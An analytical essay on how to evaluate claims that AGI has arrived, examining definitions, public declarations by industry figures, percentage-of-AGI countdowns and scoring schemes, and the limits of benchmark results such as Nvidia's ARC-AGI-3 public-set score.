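The charter doesn't specify whether "most" work includes physical work, and that choice could decide the matter before anyone runs a test. In 2020 the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46% of all wages. If these are roughly the jobs a computer-based system could take over completely, then a system that did every one of them perfectly would still fall short of "most" work. The estimate is only a rough guide. Nurses and builders also do some work on a computer, which would raise the share, and some home-based jobs depend on clients wanting to deal with a person, which would lower it. Still, if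 the charter covers physical work, Astra probably fails whatever its test scores are. Astra could meet a definition limited to work done at a computer, and test results would then settle the claim.

OpenAI's announcement doesn't provide those results. Its section on professional work compares Astra with other AI models, but the restated claim is about people.

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra matched *all* human cognitive abilities. He was also confident that Astra gets wrong some "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do". He may well be right, but the charter's definition of AGI covers only most paid work, so Brockman could be right too.

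### The declarations by Huang and Gubrud

Jensen Huang's declaration in March was about an AI that could build a company worth a billion dollars. According to Benzinga's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Drops A Bombshell*, an AI that built a viral app, earned a billion dollars and then shut down would be enough. Earning a billion dollars and being worth a billion are different tests, and the conversation used both. Fridman's question also allowed the AI to manage a team that included some humans, and it set no limit on how much they could do. In the same interview, Huang said 100,000 such agents had zero chance of building Nvidia.

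A few days after Astra's launch, Huang, whose company Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI, wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived" with the new model. If AGI already existed in March, it can't have arrived in September unless he changed his definition in between.

Mark Gubrud, a physicist, also declared in March that current models had reached AGI. His post on X drew attention because his 1997 paper contains the earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence". He argued that the models' command of language and general knowledge was at roughly a high human level and that they worked far faster than people, but he added that they still had major deficiencies.

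Gubrud's 1997 paper provides a written standard for AGI, though inventing the term doesn't make him the judge of what it applies to. The paper describes systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and are usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. His 2026 post supports the parts about knowledge and speed but offers nothing on the industrial and military part, which is probably the hardest to meet.

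| | Huang, March | Gubrud, March | Brockman, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | AI agents in general | Current models in general | GPT-6 Astra |
| Tasks | Build a billion-dollar technology company | Language and general knowledge | Not stated; computer use was the main example |
| People to match | Company founders, by implication | Highly capable people | Not stated |
| Success rate | Once seems to be enough | Not stated | Not stated |
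| Conditions | Human staff allowed; the company need not last | Not stated | Not stated |
| Date | Now | Now | "About this time" |
| Judge | Not stated | Not stated | Each reader |

Huang's definition is the strangest of the three, but it would be the easiest to check if he named a company. A business worth a billion dollars has financial records, and investigators could find out who ran it.

### Attempts to fix the criteria in advance

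*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, replaced the yes-or-no question of whether a system is AGI with a scale. "Emerging" AGI matches or somewhat outperforms an unskilled person across a wide range of mental tasks. "Competent" AGI performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most of them. "Expert" AGI reaches the 90th percentile, "virtuoso" AGI the 99th, and "superhuman" AGI outperforms everyone. The paper rated ChatGPT as emerging. It treated autonomy separately, so a system could be expert and still work only under close supervision.

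Unlike most declarations, the scale specifies which people a system must match and how well. But it didn't come with a set of tests, and it left "most" tasks as vague as OpenAI's charter did.

Google DeepMind returned to the problem of measuring AGI in March 2026, the same month as Huang's declaration. In *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, Kahn (2026) contrasted that declaration with recent research papers that propose new ways to measure AGI. DeepMind's new framework divides cognition into ten abilities, such as learning, attention and social cognition. Evaluators would give an AI system a range of tasks for each ability, keeping the questions out of its training data. They would also give the tasks to a representative sample of adults and see where the system falls among them. This would produce a profile of the system's strengths and weaknesses, with no pass mark. Several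 abilities still lacked good tests, so the company offered $200,000 in prizes for designing them.

Forecasting websites need criteria that give a definite yes or no. Metaculus, where members of the public submit probabilities, has a question about when developers will announce the first "weakly general" AI. To qualify, a single system has to convince judges in conversation that it is human, in a Turing test of the kind once used for the Loebner Prize. It also has to score 90% on a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns, score in the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, and explore all 24 rooms of the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play. A harder question about "general" AI also requires a robot that can assemble a model car.

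These criteria let strangers agree on an outcome, but they also become outdated. The Loebner Prize is no longer awarded, and the pronoun test stopped being difficult years ago. A laboratory with a system that could do most office jobs might never try it on *Montezuma's Revenge*. The forecast is therefore partly about whether anyone will run the tests, which is left out of headlines like "forecasters expect AGI" by some year.

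Microsoft and OpenAI needed a way to decide when AGI had arrived, because their agreement originally gave Microsoft rights only to technology developed before then. OpenAI's board would make that decision. *The Information* reported in December 2024 that the companies had also agreed in 2023 to define AGI as a system that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Accountants could check that, but profit is a poor measure of general ability, because a popular narrow product might earn $100 billion and a general system might lose money if competitors had one too.

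In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed who would decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI before Microsoft's share of its revenue ended. In April 2026 they revised the agreement again. Microsoft's share now runs until 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of technological progress, and its licence to OpenAI's models lasts until 2032. Reaching AGI therefore no longer changes the terms between them, as Brockman told reporters in September. It still did when TechSpot described such clauses in March.

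The two companies with the most money depending on a definition of AGI ended up doing without one. They had commercial reasons to renegotiate, including OpenAI's wish to sell through other cloud providers, so this doesn't prove that a workable definition is impossible. But it does make AGI easier to declare. Under the 2025 terms, a formal announcement by OpenAI would have gone to a panel for verification, with billions of dollars at stake. By September 2026, Brockman could welcome reporters to the AGI era without anyone having to verify the claim. Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term and that OpenAI has nothing to lose by using it as one.

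### When moving the goalposts is fair

Sceptics are sometimes right to demand something harder after AI passes a test, although people who believe AGI has arrived often accuse them of moving the goalposts.

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. By 1996 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, was winning games against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Hofstadter told *The New York Times*, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He accepted both that chess was a bad test of general intelligence and that his prediction was wrong. A sceptic who drops the test without admitting the error is rescuing a failed prediction.

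When someone dismisses an AI's success, it helps to ask what they would have said if it had failed. Suppose a critic argues in 2022 that language models can't reason, citing their poor results in mathematics. When a model wins an olympiad gold medal in 2025, the critic replies that olympiad problems never required reasoning. If failure at mathematics was evidence against the models, success has to count for something in their favour. The critic can still argue that it counts for little, perhaps because the model had seen similar problems, but needs evidence about the model or the test to support this. The critic should also write down any new criterion before the next result comes in.

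When Astra scored close to 100% on ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of the ARC Prize Foundation's test, the foundation said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". The foundation was not moving the goalposts, because it had written in December 2024, when o3 did well on the first version, that passing the test would not amount to AGI. It added that people would know AGI was here when they could no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. That criterion has no stopping point, because someone can always search a little longer. Giving a hundred researchers a month to find such a task would give it one.

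People who announce AGI can also change the standard by making it easier to meet. Forlini reports that Brockman originally expected AGI to come in one big moment, and now says it has come in bits and pieces. This may be an honest correction, since AI abilities did turn out to be very uneven. But it also makes success easier to announce, because someone can declare that an era has begun without any single system meeting the charter's definition. The charter's wording hasn't changed, so anyone can accept Brockman's account of how AGI develops and still ask whether Astra outperforms people at most valuable work.

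### Whether to drop the term

Sam Altman has been distancing himself from the term AGI. In January 2025 he called it "a very sloppy term", according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*, and preferred OpenAI's five levels of progress, which run from chatbots to AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. That August he told CNBC it was "not a super useful term" because companies and individuals define it differently, as Newsio (2025) reported. He later suggested that AGI might already have "whooshed by", according to Windows Central. In an interview that Sources' *Trailer* announced for 1 September 2026, he called it an "irrelevant marketing term", two days before Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era.

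There is a serious case for dropping the term AGI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that no level of ability will cause sudden economic effects by itself, because businesses take years or decades to reorganise around a new technology. If they are right, a company or a government would learn very little about what to do next from an announcement that AGI has arrived. Brockman partly agrees. He said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that OpenAI had once imagined a point that everyone would recognise as AGI, and that "it hasn't played out like that at all". Johnson goes further and says that without a stable definition, nobody can judge whether Astra has reached AGI.

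Thresholds can still be useful when change is gradual. Children become adults gradually, but countries still set a voting age and can argue about whether it should be 16 or 18. AI companies have also raised enormous sums by promising AGI. If everyone stops using the word when those promises come due, nobody will find out whether the companies kept them. The same is true of the many forecasts people have already made about AGI, which someone should score.

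Replacing "AGI" with another term, such as one of OpenAI's five levels, wouldn't make a claim much easier to test. Altman said that some people would call each of those levels AGI. Anyone who claims that AI has reached the fourth level, "innovators", still has to specify which system, which inventions, how much human help and who decides.

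## Checking a percentage of AGI

A percentage of AGI is only as reliable as the list of abilities behind it and the weight given to each. Someone who counts manual skill as half of general intelligence will get a very different figure from someone who leaves it out. Yet "we are 80% of the way there" sounds more exact than "we are close", and it encourages people to work out when the other 20% will arrive.

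Anyone who gives a percentage of AGI has to say which definition of AGI counts as 100% and how the parts are combined. A simple average can hide the lack of an essential skill. A learner driver who has mastered nine skills out of ten averages 90%, but will fail the driving test if the tenth is braking. Extrapolating from the percentage also requires a reason to think that each point will be about as hard to gain as the one before.

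A count of 98% also doesn't mean that AGI has a 98% chance of arriving by some date.

### How Thompson's countdown reached 98%

In *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI*, Thompson keeps a public log that gives a date, a piece of news and a link for most changes to the figure. He set the figure at 39% in May 2022, when DeepMind presented Gato, a single model that could play Atari games, caption images and stack blocks with a robot arm. He raised it to 48% in March 2023 in response to GPT-4. It reached 61% in December 2023, 88% in December 2024, 94% in April 2025 and 98% in July 2026.

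The log does not break the percentage into weighted parts. But Thompson describes what AI should be able to do at about 50%, 60% and 80%, so readers can compare those milestones with the news that led him to raise the percentage past each one.

| Level | Thompson's milestone | News that took the count past it |
|---|---|---|
| About 50% | A helpful, honest and harmless model, with a focus on truthfulness | June 2023: a Harvard method for making a model's answers more truthful (49% to 50%) |
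| About 60% | A language model with a body, able to move and handle things by itself | December 2023: Google's Gemini Ultra scores 90% on a written exam (56% to 61%) |
| About 80% | A robot that can make coffee in a strange house | September 2024: OpenAI's o1 gets top marks on written tests (76% to 81%) |

At 50% the news at least concerned the right subject, though it hardly settled it. In February 2025, with the count at 90%, Thompson recorded that GPT-4.5 had a hallucination rate of 19% on a set of questions about people. (A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.)

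The other two milestones don't match at all. In March 2023, Thompson wrote in the log that the countdown required a physical body to get to 60%, and Gemini Ultra has none. It did well on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. But GPT-4 had already scored 86.4%, far above the 34.5% listed in the log for the average person, so Gemini's higher score brought AI no closer to matching one. Thompson also credited Gemini for handling images, sound and video, which is more relevant but doesn't meet the requirement for a body.

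Someone could argue in his defence that AI had already met the 60% milestone without Gemini, because researchers had connected language models to robots by then, including a Boston Dynamics robot dog that ran with ChatGPT. But the count had stayed at 56% after the robot dog.

Something similar happened at 80%. In early September 2024 the robot maker 1X showed its humanoid, NEO, making filter coffee in a house that was new to it. Thompson listed the videos as information only, with no points. He put a question mark after the words about finding the tools, so he may have doubted how much the robot had done alone. The same month he added five points for o1, a model that works in text. An earlier coffee-making robot, from the company Figure, had left the count unchanged at 64%.

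Thompson also changed the kind of evidence that raised his count. In December 2024, he moved it from 84% to 88% because of OpenAI o3's results in competition mathematics, programming and advanced science, which are well beyond most people. Seven months later, two companies' models achieved gold-medal scores at the mathematical olympiad, and he left the count at 94%. In an entry on another model that month, he explained that the count would not change until AI gained more of an average person's abilities, for example through robots. This rule fits his definition of AGI much better, but if he had used it from the start, the count would have been a good deal lower in 2024, so the figures from 2024 and 2026 are on different scales.

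Even the meaning of 100% has changed. In February 2025, Thompson wrote that the count would reach 100% as soon as models that handle several kinds of input were combined with humanoid robots. The next month, Google presented a model built for robots and a partnership with a humanoid maker, and Thompson raised the count to 92%. By July 2026, a Google model could control a whole humanoid body, and he moved the count from 97% to 98%. He had a good reason to stop there, since the robot screwed in a light bulb on only 36% of attempts and the furniture test was still open. But he was now asking for reliable manual work, which is much more than the combination he had described in February 2025.

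These mismatches don't show that Thompson picked the numbers carelessly or in bad faith, and readers can find them only because he publishes his reasons. The percentage is best read as one well-informed person's running impression of progress, written as a number. In the 14 August 2026 issue of his newsletter, *The Memo*, Thompson (2026) printed "97 ➜ 98%" for AGI and, just below, "2/50" for superintelligence, which he tracks with a checklist. The second figure is firmer because readers know it is a count out of fifty items, even if they disagree about whether a particular item should be ticked.

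### Extrapolating the countdown

Readers of Thompson's countdown soon began to extend the line to 100%. In June 2023 one of them gave the milestones to GPT-4, which predicted AGI by 18 July 2025. In July another reader used polynomial regression and got October 2026, and in October a third reader's chart projected July 2026. In December 2023 the first reader tried GPT-4 again with six months of newer entries, and it predicted 26 January 2025, almost six months earlier than its first date.

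The count was still at 98% in mid-August 2026, so three of the four dates had passed without it reaching 100%. To get there by the October date, it had to rise two points in about two months, but the previous four points had taken 15 months.

A simple sum shows how unstable such dates are. From December 2024 to April 2025, the count rose from 88% to 94%, or 1.5 points a month. The remaining six points would have taken another four months at that pace, so AGI was due in August 2025. Over the next 15 months it rose by four points, a little over a quarter of a point a month. The last two points would then take seven and a half months, until about March 2027. The same sum for earlier stretches of the log gives other answers again:

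| Period | Rise in the count | Points per month | Date implied for 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 to March 2023 | 39% to 48% | 0.9 | January 2028 |
| March 2023 to December 2023 | 48% to 61% | 1.4 | March 2026 |
| December 2023 to December 2024 | 61% to 88% | 2.25 | May 2025 |
| December 2024 to April 2025 | 88% to 94% | 1.5 | August 2025 |
| April 2025 to July 2026 | 94% to 98% | 0.27 | March 2027 |

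The slower rise in the last row is more likely to come from the scale itself than from a slowdown in AI after April 2025. Thompson decides how many points each advance deserves when it arrives, and the total can't go above 100. If he gives many points early on, he has to give fewer near the top, however fast AI is improving. In February 2024 he added four points for Sora, a program that makes videos from text. Between January and June 2026 he logged six advances in robotics at 97%, and gave all six together one point. One was a robot hand system with a sense of touch that succeeded in 65% of attempts across 12 delicate tasks, such as moving eggs, when the best earlier system managed 35%. That system is surely closer than Sora to making coffee in a strange kitchen.

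The fast rise in the percentage in 2024 was poor evidence that AGI would come in 2025, and the slow rise since then is equally poor evidence that it is far away.

### Ten abilities with ten points each

The AGI score that Hendrycks and colleagues published in October 2025 has most of what the countdown lacks. They took their list of parts from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed over decades using factor analysis. In factor analysis, researchers give many people many different tests and look at which results rise and fall together. If people who are good at one memory test tend to be good at others, those tests probably draw on a common ability.

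The paper lists ten such abilities and gives each a weight of 10% to reward breadth. It divides most of them further. General knowledge, for example, consists of common sense, science, social science, history and culture, worth two points each. A common-sense question might ask what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete. A score of 100% means the system can do everything on the list about as well as a well-educated adult.

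| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The framework is a list of tasks with examples, and people judge by hand whether a system can do them. Hendrycks and colleagues present judging by hand as a strength, because assessors can use the best tests available at the time, whereas a fixed set of questions becomes outdated. But two assessors could give the same model different scores. The paper also tested GPT-5 in its "Auto" mode, which varies how long the model reasons about a question. A version that always reasoned at length might have scored higher on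 some abilities.

Extrapolating from the two totals is as unwise as it was with the countdown. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, so the score rose by 30 points in 29 months. At that pace, the remaining 43 points would take until early 2029. But the gains all came from seven abilities. Memory storage, memory retrieval and speed didn't improve, and they account for 23 of the 43 missing points. Two of the seven that did improve, mathematics and reading and writing, accounted for ten of the 30 points gained, and both now have full marks. A forecast that extended the trend in each ability separately would never reach 100%. That is no more believable than 2029, because two measurements can't show whether an ability that hasn't improved will start to.

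The paper scores only those two models, so it gives no figure for GPT-6 Astra or the other leading systems of 2026. The 57% score is for a model from August 2025, so it doesn't measure how close current systems are to AGI.

### One set of scores, five totals

The 57% is the arithmetic mean of the ten scores. Averaging them this way assumes that strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another, point for point. Other rules for combining the same published scores are just as easy to apply.

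GPT-5's median score is 50%, halfway between its fifth and sixth scores when all ten are in order. Someone who thinks that learning new things is central to intelligence might give memory storage a weight of 30% and divide the other 70% equally among the remaining nine abilities, which gives GPT-5 44%. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, is 0% because one of the scores is zero.

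Each rule reflects a view about how abilities work together. The geometric mean suits a job in which completely lacking any one ability makes a worker useless. It is too harsh for most jobs, and when a score is near zero, it can make a small improvement look like a breakthrough. If GPT-5 had scored one point out of ten for memory storage, its geometric mean would have jumped from 0% to 49%, while its ordinary average would have gone from 57% to 58%.

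Fares Fourati proposed a compromise in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025). It uses the generalised mean, a formula with a dial, $p$, that sets how far strong abilities can make up for weak ones. With the ten scores written as $s_1$ to $s_{10}$, each between 0 and 1, the formula is:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{s_1^{\,p} + s_2^{\,p} + \dots + s_{10}^{\,p}}{10}\right)^{1/p}$$

When $p$ is 1, $M_p$ is the ordinary average. As $p$ falls, low scores pull the result down more. At 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 the harmonic mean. Fourati averages $M_p$ over every value of $p$ from −1 to 1, which is the area under the curve divided by two. GPT-5 scores 24% on this measure.

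With GPT-5's scores, the result is 57% at $p = 1$ and 49% at $p = 0.5$. It then drops quickly to 0% at $p = 0$ and stays there for all negative values because the memory storage score is zero, so half of the range adds nothing. The whole calculation gives about 22% with an exact zero. Replacing the zero with a tiny positive number, so that the formula still works for negative values of $p$, gives 23% to 25%, depending on the number. This difference in how the zero is treated probably explains the small gap from Fourati's figure.

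| Way of combining the ten scores | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 27% | 57% |
| Median | 25% | 50% |
| Average with memory storage at 30% | 21% | 44% |
| Coherence-based measure | about 7% | 24% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 0% |

Fourati has a good objection to the ordinary average, which gives 90% to a system with full marks on nine abilities and nothing on the tenth. The coherence-based measure gives it about 36%. But that measure's averaging range, from −1 to 1, is also a choice. A range from 0 to 1 would put GPT-5 at 43%, and no experiment can show which range is correct.

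The stricter measure also makes progress look faster. GPT-5's ordinary average is about twice GPT-4's, but its coherence-based score is more than three times GPT-4's. An enthusiast could accurately cite Fourati's method as evidence of fast growth, and a sceptic could cite it as evidence that scores are still low. Since none of the five totals is the true one, the table of ten scores is more useful to a reader.

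### Thompson's objections to the score

Thompson published a critique of the paper in October 2025, on the same page as his countdown. He quotes GPT-5's score as 58%, a point above the paper's figure. In his own log, he had put GPT-4 at 48% and o3, which he considers comparable to GPT-5 when it reasons at length, at 88%. By that October, his countdown was at 95%. The gap is so wide that at least one of the two methods must be measuring something other than what most people mean by progress towards AGI.

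He first objects to the paper's target, a well-educated adult who has mastered ten fields. He argues that AGI has always meant the level of an average person and that such an adult is closer to an expert, so the paper raised the standard just as AI was about to meet it. He is wrong about the history, because people have used the term in several ways since Gubrud coined it in 1997. But his point about the standard is fair. An average adult would not get full marks for calculus either, and scoring GPT-5 against average adults would probably raise its total.

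It wouldn't raise GPT-5's score to 88%, though. An average person remembers last week's conversations, so GPT-5 would still score zero for memory storage.

His second objection is to the theory. The paper calls Cattell-Horn-Carroll the best-supported model of human cognition, while Thompson, who used to work with gifted children, calls it highly controversial. He points out that Kevin McGrew, a leading proponent of the theory and one of the paper's co-authors, regards general intelligence as a statistical artefact. The paper acknowledges the dispute and refers readers to two critical reviews from 2019. If McGrew is right, it is a little odd to add ten abilities up into one score for *general* intelligence. The individual scores would still be valid, since whether GPT-5 can recall a story it heard last week doesn't depend on the theory.

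A further difficulty, which Thompson doesn't raise, is that factor analysis groups abilities that correlate in people. They may not correlate in machines, and a list based on people could miss a weakness that hardly any person has.

Thompson also says that leaving out the body is a basic mistake, because an intelligence that can't act on the physical world isn't general. If he is right, the paper's figure is too high, and correcting it would move it further from his own. Adding manual skill as an eleventh ability with equal weight, and giving GPT-5 zero for it, lowers the score from 57% to 52%.

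His last complaint is about the authors, who include Gary Marcus of New York University, a long-standing critic of AI. Marcus is one of more than thirty authors. The others include Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Christian Szegedy, a machine-learning researcher who has worked on AI for mathematics, and neither has a reputation for doubting AI. The authors' opinions also don't affect whether a given score is right.

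The exchange shows the value of publishing an index in full. Thompson could say exactly which parts he rejected, and other people can calculate how much each objection changes the total. Someone who thinks long-term memory is unnecessary, because software can keep notes for the model, can drop that row and get 63%. A reader who thinks GPT-5 deserved more than 4 for vision can try the tasks and argue for a 6, which adds two points to the total. The table also showed developers and customers in 2025 where the technology was weakest, which is more useful than knowing the total was 57.

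Although they disagree, Thompson and the paper both treat lasting learning as unfinished. In November 2025 Thompson added a point for a Google design that keeps learning while in use. In April 2026 he gave no points to a related method from ByteDance and Peking University, which he called a stepping stone towards the breakthrough in learning that the countdown still needed. Hendrycks and colleagues give memory storage a tenth of their scale. On Thompson's scale, four points remained after November 2025 for everything still missing, including both learning and furniture.

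### OpenAI's 80%

The 80% figure that spread in late August 2026 came from interviews with OpenAI's leaders in *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (Heath, 2026), which *TIME* published eight days before the launch of GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI*, an analysis from the Chinese technology site TMTPost, attributes the figure to Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer. In TMTPost's Chinese wording, Chen estimated that OpenAI had covered "80% of the way". Around the same time, Altman said that the company was not quite at AGI but that by the end of the year it would have an internal system he would call AGI.

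TMTPost reports no method behind the 80%, such as a list of parts, their weights and a rule for combining them, and comments that nobody outside OpenAI can check the denominator. OpenAI's charter defines AGI, but Chen's 80% could refer to the share of economically valuable work that OpenAI's systems can do, the share of research problems it has solved, or just a feeling that most of the work is finished. Researchers who run a laboratory have information that outsiders lack, so the estimate has some value as a statement of confidence from someone well placed to have an opinion, but the number adds very little to that.

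If Chen's 80% was a share of the time needed to reach AGI, it conflicts with Altman's forecast. OpenAI began in December 2015, so it had been going for about 128 months. If that was 80% of the time needed, the total would be 160 months, ending in the spring of 2029. Altman expected to reach AGI in about four months. So either Chen was not measuring time, or the two men disagreed by more than two years.

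The same article shows how a summary and title can overstate such a claim. In the body, Chen estimates how far OpenAI has come, and Altman expects the company to have an internal system that *he* would call AGI. The summary at the top says OpenAI's executives claim to have completed 80% of the process. The title goes further and means "OpenAI says it will achieve AGI by the end of the year". The summary and title thus present one person's rough estimate and another's personal forecast as claims by the company's leadership and the company itself. The title also leaves out that Altman did not promise anything the public could inspect.

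Brockman, also at OpenAI, used the 80 percent figure before Chen did. By June 2026, techyes' *Brockman says we are 80 percent of the way to AGI* was sharing a short post from coverage of Elon Musk's legal battle with Altman over the company. The writer mocked the claim with "lol and also lmao". The post quotes Brockman as saying that the models are "smart and capable but they're not fully connected to the world", and that society is still working out how to integrate them.

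Brockman's explanation is more interesting than his percentage. He seems to think the missing fifth lies outside the models, in their connections to software, data and institutions. If so, a better model alone won't supply it, because much of it depends on how quickly other companies reorganise. The reports of Chen's estimate don't indicate whether he meant the same thing.

The two men gave the same figure more than two months apart. If they were using the same scale, OpenAI made no progress towards AGI during the summer it was preparing its most powerful model. Then in September, about a week after Chen's estimate appeared, Brockman told reporters "I think we're there". Astra may well have impressed him, but a figure that goes from 80% to 80% to 100% within about three months isn't a steady measure of progress, and "80%" probably just meant "most of the way".

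TMTPost suggests treating the 80% claim as marketing if OpenAI can't point by the end of 2026 to an internal system that clearly beats people on a broad, independently chosen set of valuable tasks. That is a good test of Altman's forecast, which had a date. It is a little unfair to Chen, who could have been right about the percentage and still have needed another three years for the rest.

### Why the last few percent may be the hardest

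The last 2% of a project can take much more than a fiftieth of the total effort, though people who hear "98%" tend to assume it won't. Programmers have an old joke about this, which they credit to Tom Cargill of Bell Labs: the first 90% of the code takes the first 90% of the time, and the remaining 10% takes the other 90%.

One reason is that people do the easy parts first. Companies work on whatever is improving and brings in customers. For language models, that has meant writing, programming and mathematics, where text is plentiful and a computer can check many of the answers. Abilities that are still missing after several years are missing partly because they have been hard to improve. GPT-5's missing points were concentrated in memory, speed and vision, where its developers had made less progress despite having strong reasons to try.

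Reliability also matters. A system that works nine times out of ten can look good in a demonstration, but many jobs require a long chain of steps, and one failure can spoil the whole job. The robot results that Thompson cites for July 2026 include an 89.6% success rate for precise insertion, such as putting a peg into a hole. If a bookcase needs 20 insertions and each succeeds or fails independently, a robot with that success rate will complete all 20 without a mistake only 11% of the time. With a 99% success rate for each insertion, it would do so 82% of the time. The demonstration would look nearly the same in both cases, although the better robot fails about a tenth as often on each insertion. Robots that detect and correct their own mistakes do better than this calculation predicts, and Google's system can do this to some extent.

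Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's work on self-driving software, calls this the "march of nines". In his experience, going from 90% to 99% takes about as much work as reaching 90% did, and going from 99% to 99.9% takes as much again. On a scale from 0 to 100, the first stretch of work adds 90 points, the second adds nine and the third adds 0.9. If AGI requires 99.9%, two-thirds of the work is still left when the scale reaches 90%.

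The last missing ability can also be the most important one. A person who can't form new memories can't do most jobs without constant help, however clever they are. That loss lowers an average of ten abilities by only ten points, but an employer would probably see it as the difference between someone who can do the job and someone who can only answer questions about it.

None of this proves that progress on the remaining points will be slow. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the score for on-the-spot reasoning rose from zero to seven, and the score for hearing rose from zero to six. A sceptic in 2023 could have called on-the-spot reasoning the core of intelligence and said language models would never reach it. A zero shows that nobody had solved the problem when the model was tested, and sometimes a single new method solves most of it within a year or two. The missing points might also matter less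 than they seem to if engineers can work around them, as they already do by giving a model with no lasting memory a file of notes to read at the start of each session.

So the size of the remainder is a poor guide to how long it will take, in either direction. It is more useful to ask whoever gives the figure what the missing part contains and what progress anyone has made on it in the past year. Thompson's last 2% includes a robot that can assemble furniture, and success rates on the component movements are public. OpenAI would have to say what Chen's last 20% contains before anyone could check progress on it.

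## Checking a claim against benchmark scores

People who say AGI is near usually cite a benchmark score. The score is normally accurate, and the mistakes are in what they conclude from it. In August 2026, Nvidia announced a score of 100% on a test with "AGI" in its name. Within a week, Jensen Huang cited the result on an earnings call and also said there that AI had achieved AGI for many tasks. The score was real, but it came from 25 practice games that anyone can download.

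### What to find out about a score

It makes sense to ask the following questions in order, because a bad answer to an early one can make the rest unnecessary.

1. What are the tasks? A benchmark's name is a poor guide. MMLU stands for "massive multitask language understanding", but the test consists of multiple-choice questions with four options, so guessing gets 25%.
2. Is the test set private? If the questions and answers are on the web, a model may have seen them in training, which is known as contamination.
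3. Who ran the test, and how many times did they try? Singh and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tried 27 versions of its models on a popular ranking site before it released Llama 4. The best of 27 results is partly luck.
4. What harness did the testers use, and what did the run cost? The harness is the software around a model, such as its memory, tools, retries and supervision. It can change a score a great deal without changing the model.
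5. How well do people do, and which people? Some human baselines come from experts and others from whoever answered an advertisement.
6. How many of the questions are faulty? In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain an error, so a score of 97% would be suspicious. Faults can also help a weak system. Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that a program that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in a customer-service test, because leaving everything unchanged counted as success.
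7. How much room is left at the top? A benchmark is saturated when the best systems all score so high that it no longer separates them.

### Nvidia's 100% on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes turn-based games that avoid language and outside knowledge. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and a few permitted actions, and has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things.

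The score compares the number of actions an AI needs on each level with the number people needed. An AI gets 100% if it finishes every level of every game at least as efficiently as the human baseline. An AI that scores 30% may have finished more than 30% of the levels, because it loses credit when it uses more actions than the human baseline.

On 21 August, Nvidia (2026) announced that its agent system, AVO, had used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to finish all 183 levels of the 25 public games in 6,624 actions. AVO gives the model a lasting memory, so the model can continue when its working context fills up. A supervisor program also checks for signs that the agent is repeating itself without making progress and steers it towards another approach. Nvidia first used AVO to speed up low-level code for its chips, so the system's success at puzzle games is some evidence that the design is general.

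François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, objected a few hours later. According to 新智元's *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026), he wrote that 100% on the public demonstration set was not 100% on ARC-AGI-3, and compared the claim to clearing a video game's tutorial and saying you had finished the game. Nvidia has since reworded its post to state that these are "not results on the semi-private or fully private competition sets". According to an editor's note, it made the change to clarify the distinction.

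The ARC Prize foundation keeps two sets of hidden games. Under its testing policy, staff use the semi-private set to test commercial models. This requires sending the games to AI companies' servers, so the companies must agree to keep no data, and the foundation accepts that some may leak anyway. The foundation uses the fully private set to judge its competition and gives only a few trusted parties access to it.

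Chollet's comparison with a tutorial is a little misleading, because the same policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones. The problem is that developers can study the public games. Someone who has seen all 25 can adjust the agent's memory, instructions and view of the grid until it succeeds at every game, without telling it any rules, and those adjustments may not help with a 26th game. Nvidia says that several elements of its interface drew on VISTA, an earlier system that had already finished the same 183 levels. 新智元 counted AVO as the third system with a perfect public score since late July, and all three used Claude Opus 5.

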